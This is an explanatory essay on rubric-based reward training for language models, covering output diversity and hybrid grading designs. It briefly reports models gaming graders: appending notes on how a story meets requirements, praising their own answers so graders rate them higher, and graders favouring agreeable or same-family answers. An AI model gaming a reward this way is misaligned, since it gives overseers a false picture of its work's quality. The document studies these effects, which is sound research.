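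Each model wrote six stories for each of 32 prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then compared the models two at a time, looking at both sets of six without knowing which model wrote which. It rated the difference in variety from −3 to +3, where 1 meant slightly more diverse and 3 substantially more. The researchers repeated each comparison with the stories in three random orders and converted the average margin into a score:

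score = 1/2 + margin / 6

RISE-RL's overall diversity score was 5.8% higher than the untrained model's. If the untrained model scored close to 0.5, the gain is about 0.03, or less than a fifth of a point on the judge's scale, which is small for a test with only 32 prompts. But RISE-RL used the same kind of summed reward as ordinary training, so the result is some evidence against the claim that such a reward must make stories more alike. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because RISE-RL's hints may have supplied the extra variety. In a larger model, the hints raised the spread of the model's word choices, measured as entropy, from 0.9 to 3.5 before it fell again.

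The judge also assessed only variety of expression: language, structure, viewpoint, tone and imagery. It was told not to require different plots or themes, since the prompt might have set those. Six stories with the same twist could therefore count as varied if each told it differently.

One prompt asked for a scene from a gladiator's day, with no combat. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model and the version trained with RISE-RL both called their stories "The Weight of the Gladius", while the version given ordinary training chose a different title. But both trained versions gave the gladiator a dead brother and a fight in the arena, and both ended with a word count and a note on the story's sensory details and political themes. The untrained model's story had no such note.

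A single prompt can't establish a pattern, but a note pointing out how the story meets the requirements is an obvious way to win points from a grader with a list. A model that learns to write such notes could add one to every story. The stories would then be alike because of what the list rewards rather than what it omits.

### Narrowing without a list

Training on overall preferences also reduces variety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people are likely to prefer. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which this training made a model's answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts.

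Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through several kinds of training to find out where variety is lost. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the starting model's variety.

| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from better and worse pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
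|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before reinforcement learning. The Think version lost the most when it imitated answers from two other models. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources and lost less at that stage, even though its training began from the already narrowed Think model. It lost more when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Models had judged some of those pairs, so human taste alone doesn't explain this loss.

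For stories, the effective number of different answers among the sixteen fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both Think and Instruct. A model judge preferred their stories to the starting model's more than 97% of the time. The versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety but won about half their comparisons. Their training didn't reward good stories, so their 93% average doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. On school mathematics problems, where the reward applied directly, reinforcement learning, the last stage of Instruct's training, removed 37% of the starting model's variety.

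When answers become less varied, some of the lost variety is wrong answers, which nobody would want back. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much on tasks with checkable answers. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the fall in variety remained on a test of following formatting instructions, and 38% remained on one programming test.

A model's answers may have lost much of their variety before a developer applies any checklist. The Qwen3 models that Hou and colleagues started from had already been trained as chatbots, which left less variety for a checklist to remove.

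A list might preserve more variety than a preference score does. A model that predicts people's preferences can give an ordinary narrator a slightly higher score on every prompt, and training can magnify that advantage. A list that doesn't mention voice gives an ordinary narrator no such advantage if the grader applies it fairly. This argument is based on how the rewards work and needs to be tested.

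### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would train copies of one model with the same prompts, procedure, and penalty for moving away from the starting version, and vary only the reward. One copy would train on summed checklist scores, another on an overall mark from the same grader, and a third on a score learned from people's choices.

The researchers would then have to compare the copies when each had moved equally far from the starting model, since a reward that changes the model faster could look more harmful than it is. They would also need to compare answers of similar length and quality, judging quality without the list, because a copy could appear more varied just by still writing bad stories. Stories by people would show how much variety to expect.

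The two studies closest to this design are incomplete because Hou and colleagues didn't train a model on preferences and Karouzos and colleagues didn't train one on lists. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on both summed and overall scores, so part of the comparison would mainly require measuring how varied such models' answers are.

### People who write for a rubric

In people, it is easier to change only the incentive. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and 400 others write a short pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group had an AI assistant. Half could earn a bonus for originality, and the other half for a good grade on a rubric. For stories, the rubric covered organization and technique.

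When people wrote stories without AI, the incentive made little difference to how alike the stories were. For pitches written without AI, paying for originality made the texts significantly more varied on three of seven embedding measures. Jo and Raghavan suggest that story writing, the looser task, let people differ regardless of the incentive. The rubric for pitches also rewarded clear information about the product, which probably encouraged people to repeat the camera's features in the words they were given.

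The incentive mattered more when people had AI. Pitches written for originality were more varied than those written for the rubric on six of seven measures. Stories usually differed in the same direction, but the difference was too small to be reliable. In the typical pitch, 87% of the three-word phrases came from the AI when people wrote for the rubric, compared with 67% when they wrote for originality. The work written for originality was somewhat weaker technically.

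AI had a clearer effect than the rubric. Texts written with AI were significantly more alike than texts written without it in 19 of 28 comparisons. People recovered much of the lost variety by editing, since the AI's first full drafts were far more similar to one another than the final texts were.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a list. The originality bonus went only to the top entries in a competition, while anyone who passed a threshold could earn the rubric bonus. Competition alone might have made people try harder to stand out. No group wrote without either incentive, so the results also can't show whether the rubric made texts more alike or the originality bonus made them more varied.

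Unlike adults who write once for a few dollars, pupils may face similar criteria for years and learn from each grade what earns points, which is closer to how a model trains. They may plausibly learn to write to the rubric, but Panadero and Jonsson found little evidence for most complaints about rubrics, so plausibility alone isn't enough to show that pupils do this. The results without AI suggest that the effect may depend on how much of the text the rubric dictates.

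Answers can also come out alike when nobody uses a rubric. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 333 people and AI agents produced 427 stories in stages, with each contributor planning, writing, reviewing or revising. The instructions asked everyone to make the story as creative as possible. Readers rated the all-AI stories as more creative than the all-human ones, but the all-AI stories were less varied. Stories that a person planned and AI completed were as creative as the all-AI ones and more varied. Who chooses the initial idea may therefore matter as much for variety as how anyone grades the result.

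### Rewarding variety directly

Developers can keep the checklist and also reward variety. Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer. Suppose twelve of sixteen ghost stories have an ordinary narrator, four have a dog as narrator, and all score 0.8. The adjusted rewards are 0.8 / 0.75, or about 1.07, for the ordinary stories and 0.8 / 0.25, or 3.2, for the dog stories. The method raised the share of valid answers that the model could find from 16% to 44% on a set of problems about inferring causes, and from 32% to 90% on problems about reconstructing three-dimensional shapes.

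No two stories are identical, though, so a program needs a rule for which ones count as the same. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses distances between embeddings instead of exact matches and cuts the reward of any answer that has many close neighbors. In a navigation task with four equally good destinations, ordinary GRPO sent everything to one of them, while the new method sent between 23.6% and 25.8% to each. The method also made a text-to-image system's output more varied, but the paper does not test it on stories or with rewards from checklists. An embedding that mostly captures subject matter might place the dog's story and the ordinary one close together.

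These methods aim to produce each kind of answer in proportion to its reward, which can result in a lot of mediocre work. Suppose two excellent kinds of story score 0.8 each and twenty dull kinds score 0.4 each. If the proportions match the rewards exactly, 83% of the stories will be dull.

d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this by storing one correct example of each solution the model finds and training on all of them equally. Both accuracy and variety improved. But their program can tell whether a solution is correct, and a list can't do that for a story. If a developer stored only stories with high list scores, a story whose merits were not on the list would never get in.

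Some remedies do not change the reward. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied. d'Aliberti and colleagues got more solutions by combining answers from two models that had settled on different ones. This takes few resources, and it suggests that models do not always come to resemble one another when each one's answers become less varied.

A reward for variety can help preserve answers whose merits the criteria don't list. Suppose fifteen of sixteen answers to the bakery owner are conventional plans that score 0.83, and one advises against opening a second shop and scores 0.42. If the fifteen plans count as the same answer and each score is divided by the number of answers of its kind, each plan gets about 0.06 and the advice not to open keeps its 0.42, now the highest reward in the group. But an answer that told the owner to sell the bakery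 and buy a boat, and properly set out the costs and risks, would also score 0.42 and be just as rare. Both would get the same adjusted reward, and someone would still have to know which one to follow.

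## Scoring with a list and an overall judgment together

Advice not to open a second shop and advice to sell up and buy a boat both score 0.42 on the bakery list, though any experienced adviser could tell them apart. Hybrid scoring tries to use that ability by adding an overall judgment to the list. The list should catch omissions, and the overall judgment should credit merits that the list's author didn't foresee.

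Whether both happen depends on how the two combine. There are five main designs:

- The grader gives one overall mark with the list in view.
- One or two graders give a list score and an overall mark, and a formula blends them.
- The list sets minimum requirements, and an overall judgment ranks the answers that meet them.
- The grader uses the list but may set it aside if it seems misleading.
- A model compares answers during training and revises the criteria to fit what it finds.

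### Blending two marks

Suppose a grader who hasn't seen the list gives the conventional plan an overall mark of 0.50, the advice not to open 0.95 and the boat 0.10. If λ is the weight of the list, then

blend = λ × list score + (1 − λ) × overall mark

The plan leads the advice by 0.41 on the list, and the advice leads the plan by 0.45 in the overall marks. The advice therefore wins only if

0.45 × (1 − λ) > 0.41 × λ

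which means that λ must be below 0.45 / 0.86, or about 0.52.

| Weight of the list | Conventional plan | Advice not to open | Buying a boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The blended scores for the advice and the boat differ at any weight below 1. But with equal weights, the advice scores less than 0.02 above the plan, and it would have scored below the plan if the grader had given the advice 0.90 instead of 0.95.

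Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either, because influence depends on how far apart the marks are. A grader who agrees about the order but avoids the ends of the scale might give the plan 0.70 and the advice 0.80. The advice then gets the higher combined score only if the list's weight is below about 0.2.

A developer can work out the weight λ from people's choices instead of guessing it. If a panel of experts prefers the advice to the plan, λ must be below 0.52. Suppose the panel also prefers a plain, thorough plan (0.75 on the list, 0.60 overall) to an eloquent one with large gaps (0.25 and 0.80). Then λ must also be above 0.29. If a third choice required λ to be above 0.6, no fixed λ would reproduce all three choices.

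*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applies this method to the weights of separate criteria. The researchers tried it on 80 people's ratings, using one to eight of each person's choices to narrow down the weights. The method can detect a rater whose choices fit no weighted sum, which gives a practical test of whether Sadler's objection to sums applies to that rater. The weights still need to be checked on new comparisons.

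A blend also can't be better than its overall mark. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Rubric System* that model graders may prefer answers that agree with the user to answers that are true. This bias would hurt the advice, because the owner wants a second shop. If the grader gave the plan 0.80 and the advice 0.70, the plan would lead on both marks, and no weighting could put the advice first.

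Length is a similar risk, since it accounted for much of the lawyers' preference in *JUDGMENTBENCH*. With equal weights, an answer that gains 0.1 on the overall mark through padding can lose 1.2 of the list's 12 points and still get the same combined score. A gain on one mark can therefore offset a loss on the other, just as a gain on one list item can offset a loss on another.

### Minimum requirements before ranking

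Some omissions should disqualify an answer however good the rest of it is, so the list is used as a gate. Suppose the bakery answers must include a cost projection and a discussion of risks. All three pass, and the overall ranking then puts the advice first and the boat last, without anyone having had to think of the oven beforehand.

Suppose the list's author adds a staffing plan to the requirements, because it seems essential to anyone who expects advice on opening a shop. The advice then fails and is never ranked, even if its overall mark is 1.0. In a blend with equal weights, the missing staffing plan lowers its score by only 0.08. If the author also requires financing, the conventional plan fails too.

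The design is therefore very sensitive to a single mistaken requirement. Sadler's test for a complete list suggests that a requirement is essential only if nobody can imagine an outstanding answer without it. A staffing plan fails this test. The person writing the list could require a staffing plan only when the answer recommends opening, but would first have to realize that a good answer might not recommend it.

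Requirements that the user has stated and a program can check, such as a word limit, are safer. In the system from Jia and colleagues, who work mainly at Alibaba, these checks can act as a gate or as a term in the reward:

R = s + γ Σ φ

Here s is the answer's rating against another answer, on a scale from −2 to 2. Each φ is +1 if the answer passes a check and −1 if it fails, and γ is the weight given to the checks. Failing a check instead of passing it lowers the total score by 2γ. With γ at 0.25, an excellent answer that breaks one rule loses half a point and can still win.

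*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives some evidence that such checks help. Its reward combines criteria written for each prompt with programs that check hard constraints. The researchers call this reward hybrid, but it includes no separate overall judgment. Training on it improved the starting model on all the benchmarks compared, which covered instruction following, general chat and writing. Rubicon-Preview, another model trained with rubric rewards, improved on several open-ended tests but got worse at following instructions. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the checks may not explain the whole difference.

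### One overall mark with the list in view

The best-known evidence for hybrid scoring comes from Gunjal and colleagues. In one experiment, they trained a small model on medical questions, using several kinds of overall mark as the reward, and tested it on 1,000 other questions from HealthBench.

| What the grader saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
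| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A list that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A list that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A list that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiment, which used different training questions, an overall mark given with the list in view improved HealthBench results by up to 31% in relative terms over an overall mark given without the list. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was up to 7%. The mark given with the list also did better than a weighted sum of the same criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights can be brittle.

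The labels that mark criteria as essential, important or optional may also matter less than expected. In a further test, a model scored 38.8% without the labels and 37.2% with them, so the grader apparently did not need them to weigh the criteria.

These results provide little evidence about unlisted merit, because the researchers told the grader to rate the answer's overall quality when there was no list, but to rate quality "based on how well it satisfies the rubrics" when there was one. A grader that follows the second instruction gives no credit for the discovery about the oven. Its mark can reflect how the criteria work together, which a sum can't, but both count only the listed criteria.

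HealthBench, the main test, has the same limitation because it also grades answers against lists. A model that learns to satisfy one set of medical lists should do well on another. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, combining a list with an overall judgment worked better than adding up the scores for each criterion, but it still left the model's answers less appropriate than before training.

A developer could instead ask for overall quality and offer the list as a guide, but the grader might still follow the list too closely. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, measured how much a bad list can mislead. They trained two small models as graders. Each had to choose the better of two answers, and the worse answer had the more attractive style. GPT-5 rated the lists on how well they captured the request and separated the better answer from the worse one. The table gives the share of correct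 choices on 300 pairs that had at least one good and one poor list.

| Grader | No list | Random list | Good list | Poor list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3 | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

A poor list lowered accuracy by about 11 points compared with no list. These graders gave an overall verdict and didn't have to add up points, so they could have ignored the list, but often they didn't. GPT-5 rated the lists partly by whether they favored the right answer, which exaggerates the difference between good and poor ones. Even so, the bakery list would count as poor by that standard, and a grader that saw it might well choose the conventional plan.

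A list can also bring a model's overall mark closer to people's marks. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five models give single marks to 24,728 essays by American pupils. Agreement with human marks rose for all five models when the prompt included the full rubric instead of only the marking scale. For the best model, it rose from 0.533 to 0.601, where 1 is perfect agreement.

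On a different set of essays, where the models marked six traits, the full descriptions lowered the best model's agreement with human marks from 0.321 to 0.235. This suggests that a detailed rubric may work better as background for one mark than as instructions for several, but the two sets differed in their pupils, scales and rubrics. The human marks also reflect conventional standards for essays, so closer agreement with them doesn't show that a model detected anything the rubric left out.

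### Judging the parts before the whole

Organizations face a similar problem when they hire people or choose a strategy. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, recommend rating the parts of a decision separately and judging the whole only at the end. They call this the mediating assessments protocol.

The idea goes back to 1956, when Kahneman redesigned the Israeli Army's recruit interviews after finding that interviewers' overall ratings predicted recruits' success poorly. He had interviewers score six traits, including punctuality and sociability, and then give an intuitive rating. The simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than an impression from an unstructured interview. The intuitive rating was also useful, and the two together predicted best.

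This result favors judgment more than most of the research on formulas and experts, in which experts' departures from their usual weights seldom helped. The difference may be that these interviewers had to consider each trait before forming a final view. But the article gives no figures for the army study, and predicting how a recruit will perform is a different task from grading a finished answer.

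When a company uses the protocol to consider an acquisition, the team investigating the deal rates how strongly the evidence on each topic supports or weighs against the deal, regardless of how important the topic is. Board members review these ratings one at a time, first on their own and then as a group. They avoid general comments until every rating is on display, then discuss the deal as a whole and vote.

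Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against explicit weights, partly because weights can't capture how the criteria interact. They do recommend putting make-or-break questions first, such as whether a new technology will work. A discovery such as accounting fraud can end the discussion early. Fraud would ruin almost any acquisition, so it is a much safer reason for rejection than a missing staffing plan.

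An adviser who graded this way could give the advice against opening a low mark for staffing and still rank it first. The ratings also have an advantage over ordinary criteria, because a rating of the market evidence can count against opening a shop, while the bakery list gives 3 points for any market analysis, whatever it concludes.

The protocol itself has had little testing. A venture capital firm that adopted it reported saving time and making several better investments, but the authors expect measurable effects to take years.

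*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes model graders trained to work in a similar order. One model writes a list of criteria for the prompt. Another discusses two answers criterion by criterion, gives an overall justification and then picks the better answer. The two models are trained in turns, and each earns a reward when the final choice matches the one people made. The method improved average scores on tests of predicting people's preferences by 4.7%. The researchers did not isolate the effect of leaving the verdict until last, so the gain may come from better lists.

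Rating the parts first is meant to limit the halo effect, in which a general impression influences judgments of separate qualities. For example, an investor impressed by a product demonstration may rate the management team too highly. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, studied the effect in 140 essays, nearly all by learners of English. Human raters gave each essay an overall mark before marking ten aspects, such as accuracy and logic.

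The marks for different aspects were closely related. Language models asked only for an overall mark also gave scores that correlated well with the marks for separate aspects. Good agreement on ten criteria can therefore hide the fact that one overall impression shaped all ten marks. Some of the overlap is real, because people who write accurately often write fluently too, and these figures can't fully separate that from a halo effect.

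If the same grader gives both the overall mark and the list marks, a halo effect would count the grader's general impression twice in the combined score, because that impression would also influence the list marks. Using a separate grader for each avoids this and keeps the list from anchoring the overall mark.

Bannò and colleagues also looked at each essay's strengths and weaknesses relative to its own average. Models were generally better than a single human rater at finding weaknesses, while people were better at finding strengths. All the strengths were on the list of aspects, so the result doesn't show who would notice an unlisted one. But it gives some reason to have a model check for faults and a person make the overall judgment.

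### Permission to set the list aside

Kawabata and Sugawara used their finding about poor lists to train a grader that can reject them. For each pair of answers in their training data, a model wrote sixteen lists. They then measured how each list changed the grader's confidence in the answer people had preferred, using

m = log P(preferred answer) − log P(other answer)

m is positive when the grader favors the right answer. A list counted as helpful if it led to the right verdict and raised m above its value without a list. It counted as misleading if it led to the wrong verdict and lowered m. During training, the grader was rewarded for choosing the right answer and for identifying which kind of list it had. After training, if the grader labels a list misleading, it judges the pair again without a list.

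Because the grader sees both answers before it labels the list, it can accept a list for one pair and reject it for another. If people preferred the answer that advised against opening the bakery, the bakery list would count as misleading for that pair. After enough similar cases, the grader might learn to reject lists that take the user's plan for granted. But it would have to reject the whole list, including the useful criteria on costs and risks.

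Graders trained with lists predicted preferences more accurately than similar graders trained without them. Average accuracy across four tests rose from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu 3 and from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3. A Tulu model trained on the new grader's choices won a length-adjusted 25.0% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.0% when the earlier grader was used.

But better lists can matter more than being allowed to reject bad ones. With lists from a much larger model, Tulu 3 reached an average accuracy of 70.4% without being trained to reject bad ones. For Qwen3, the larger model's lists and the new method worked about equally well.

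Letting a grader override the list's verdicts improves accuracy only when the list is wrong in more than half of the cases the grader reverses. Suppose a list picks the better of two answers in 80 of 100 pairs, and a grader reverses its verdict in 20 of them. The number of correct verdicts rises to 84 if the list was wrong in 12 of those 20, but falls to 72 if it was wrong in only 6.

The managers described earlier who often overruled a hiring test apparently didn't meet this standard. Letting people override rules freely can also bring back the favoritism that led firms to adopt them. A model grader that favors answers from its own model family, for example, could override the list whenever it ranks those answers low.

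Kawabata and Sugawara's grader has less freedom, because training rewards it for rejecting lists that would lead it to disagree with people's choices. But those choices can reflect prejudice too. A developer could record each override and have other experts judge the same pair without knowing its source. This would also show how often the list was misleading.

### Criteria written after reading the answers

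A grader can also bring an unlisted merit into the list. In the system from Jia and colleagues, a model first describes the important differences between two answers and then writes weighted criteria based on them. A fixed guideline tells it what kinds of criteria to prefer and which faults to treat as unacceptable. It compares the answers on each criterion, with a score from −2 to 2, and a separate step takes the weighted average:

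s = Σ (wₖ × vₖ) / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and vₖ is the score for the comparison. For the bakery, the model might add a criterion for considering what limits sales, which only one answer does. Suppose this criterion has a weight of 5, market analysis 2, costs 2 and staffing 1. If the advice scores +2, −1, 0 and −2 respectively, then s is (10 − 2 + 0 − 2) / 10, or 0.6, and the advice wins. The list's author didn't have to foresee the oven, but the result depends on the model identifying it as important.

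The system scored higher when it saw the answers before writing the criteria. On RewardBench v2, a broad test of choosing between answers, the full system scored 90.7. It scored 88.9 when it saw both answers but did not describe their differences, and 86.2 when it wrote the criteria from the question alone. The corresponding scores on a set of Chinese preferences were 82.3, 80.6 and 75.5.

Jia and colleagues also used the system to train a large model. It averaged 71.3 over five public tests, compared with 68.4 for a model trained on a conventional overall score learned from preferences. Most of the gain came from tests of judging writing and following many instructions. The score for emotional intelligence fell from 82.2 to 81.2. The researchers also saw clearer positions and less hedging in the trained model's answers, but they support this with selected examples.

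The system mostly moves favoritism to an earlier step, because a model that already prefers one answer can write criteria that suit that answer. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the grader may form a preference as soon as it sees both answers, and that describing the differences first reduces this risk without eliminating it.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, keep the original list and add to it during training. At each step, another model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the model in training and one from an earlier version of it. The comparisons yield about eight new criteria for each prompt after duplicates are removed.

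Comparing answers side by side can expose new ways of cheating as well as new merits. In earlier work, a model learned to praise its own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and graders believed it. Nobody is likely to list this fault in advance, but it is easy to spot beside an answer without it.

Their mathematical argument concerns the effect of missing criteria on training. If true quality is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria, then

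error in the training step ≤ G × (total weight of unlisted criteria)

where G measures how strongly the model's answers respond to changes in its settings. Adding genuine criteria lowers this limit. But the argument assumes that quality is a sum, which Sadler disputes, and that the new criteria are correct.

One of their own examples shows how a new criterion can be wrong. The list for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide gives credit for mentioning that limewater turns milky. They describe adding that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a desirable quality missing from the list. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that statement would reward an error.

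Even a correct criterion changes the ranking only if it has enough weight. One about what limits the bakery's sales would have to outweigh the plan's five-point lead. The comparisons also have to include an answer with the merit in question. If each version of the model advises against opening in one of every fifty answers, there is only about a 28% chance that eight pairs will include that advice.

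Training with the added criteria improved results by up to 8% over training with the original lists alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) later found smaller gains from adding criteria in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, which tested several methods on seven benchmarks in medicine, science and psychology. The average score rose from 59.4 to 59.5 for one model and from 64.0 to 65.4 for a larger one.

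Their own method scored higher, at 61.9 and 66.4, though it adds no new merits to the list. It makes a criterion stricter when every answer meets it and easier when none does, while keeping the criterion's purpose. It also trains the model on better answers that the model wrote while seeing the list, which may account for part of the gain. Still, changing a list can improve average results without making the list more complete, because a criterion that every answer meets gives the model nothing to learn from.

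In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace a criterion only when all eight of a model's current answers get full credit on it. Another model may then write a substitute based on differences between the answers that the remaining criteria miss. The team tried this on video scripts and compared three kinds of substitute.

| Criteria used in training | Average script score out of 100 |
|---|---|
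| Fixed list for each prompt | 71.98 |
| Substitutes that reward a desired quality | 73.96 |
| A mixture of both kinds | 74.63 |
| Substitutes that penalize a flaw | 75.80 |

Criteria about flaws let the writer choose how to fix them, which suits a task with many good answers. But revising a list did not always help, since two other revision methods that Tian and colleagues adapted for comparison scored slightly below the corresponding fixed lists.

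New criteria can also impose their own conventions. In one case, all eight scripts about a ghost contained the required elements, so the criterion for those elements was replaced with one for whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure and got no points because this left the supernatural events unexplained. That may be a fault, but some readers value this kind of ambiguity.

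The rule about which criteria to replace limits how much the method could help the advice not to open. Suppose every answer is either that advice or a conventional plan. They all meet the criteria for costs and risks, so the method can replace those criteria, which are worth 5 points. It has to keep the criteria for market analysis and staffing, which only the plans meet. Even if the replacements give all 5 points to the advice for its discovery about the oven and none to the plans, both kinds of answer score 5 out of 12, so the advice can at best tie.

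### Objections answered and merits tested

No design answers all the objections to hybrid scoring.

| Design | Objection it helps to answer | Objection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mark with the list in view | A fixed sum ignores how criteria interact | The list can anchor the mark |
| Blend with separate graders | The list anchors the overall mark, or a halo colors the list | The overall mark can reward length or flattery |
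| Minimum requirements, then ranking | Easy points make up for a fatal fault | A requirement may not be essential |
| Parts before the whole | An early impression colors each part | The final judgment can still be biased |
| Permission to set the list aside | A misleading list decides the result | Overrides can hide favoritism |
| Criteria from comparisons | Nobody foresaw the merit | A grader can write criteria to suit a favorite |

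None of these experiments separately tested whether a method recognizes merits missing from the original list. They measured average scores or agreement with people's choices, and a method can improve both without recognizing any such merit. Rezaei and colleagues used fixed test lists that contain none of the criteria added in training, so an answer would get no credit there for a newly discovered merit. Their other tests included general chat benchmarks, where such a merit could count, but the results don't show whether it did.

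Preference tests such as those in Kawabata and Sugawara come closer, because people may have chosen an answer for a reason that wasn't on any list. But nobody sorted the pairs by reason, so a grader that got better at spotting factual errors would score higher even if it still missed every original idea.

Tian and colleagues provide the most direct human evidence. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which training method had produced them, and each pair received three ratings. In 38 pairs, the majority preferred the script from the model trained with criteria about flaws, and in 13 they preferred the one from the model trained with a fixed list. This is good evidence that revising the criteria improved the scripts. But the students weren't professional screenwriters, and they may have preferred the scripts produced with the revised criteria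 for their clearer plots, a quality many ordinary lists already include.

To test whether a grading design credits merit that the list omits, researchers would need pairs of answers in which experts prefer the one the list ranks lower, for a reason that no criterion covers. They could then count how often each design picks the answer the experts chose. They would also need pairs in which the list ranks the answers correctly, because a grader that always chose the unusual answer would pass the first test.
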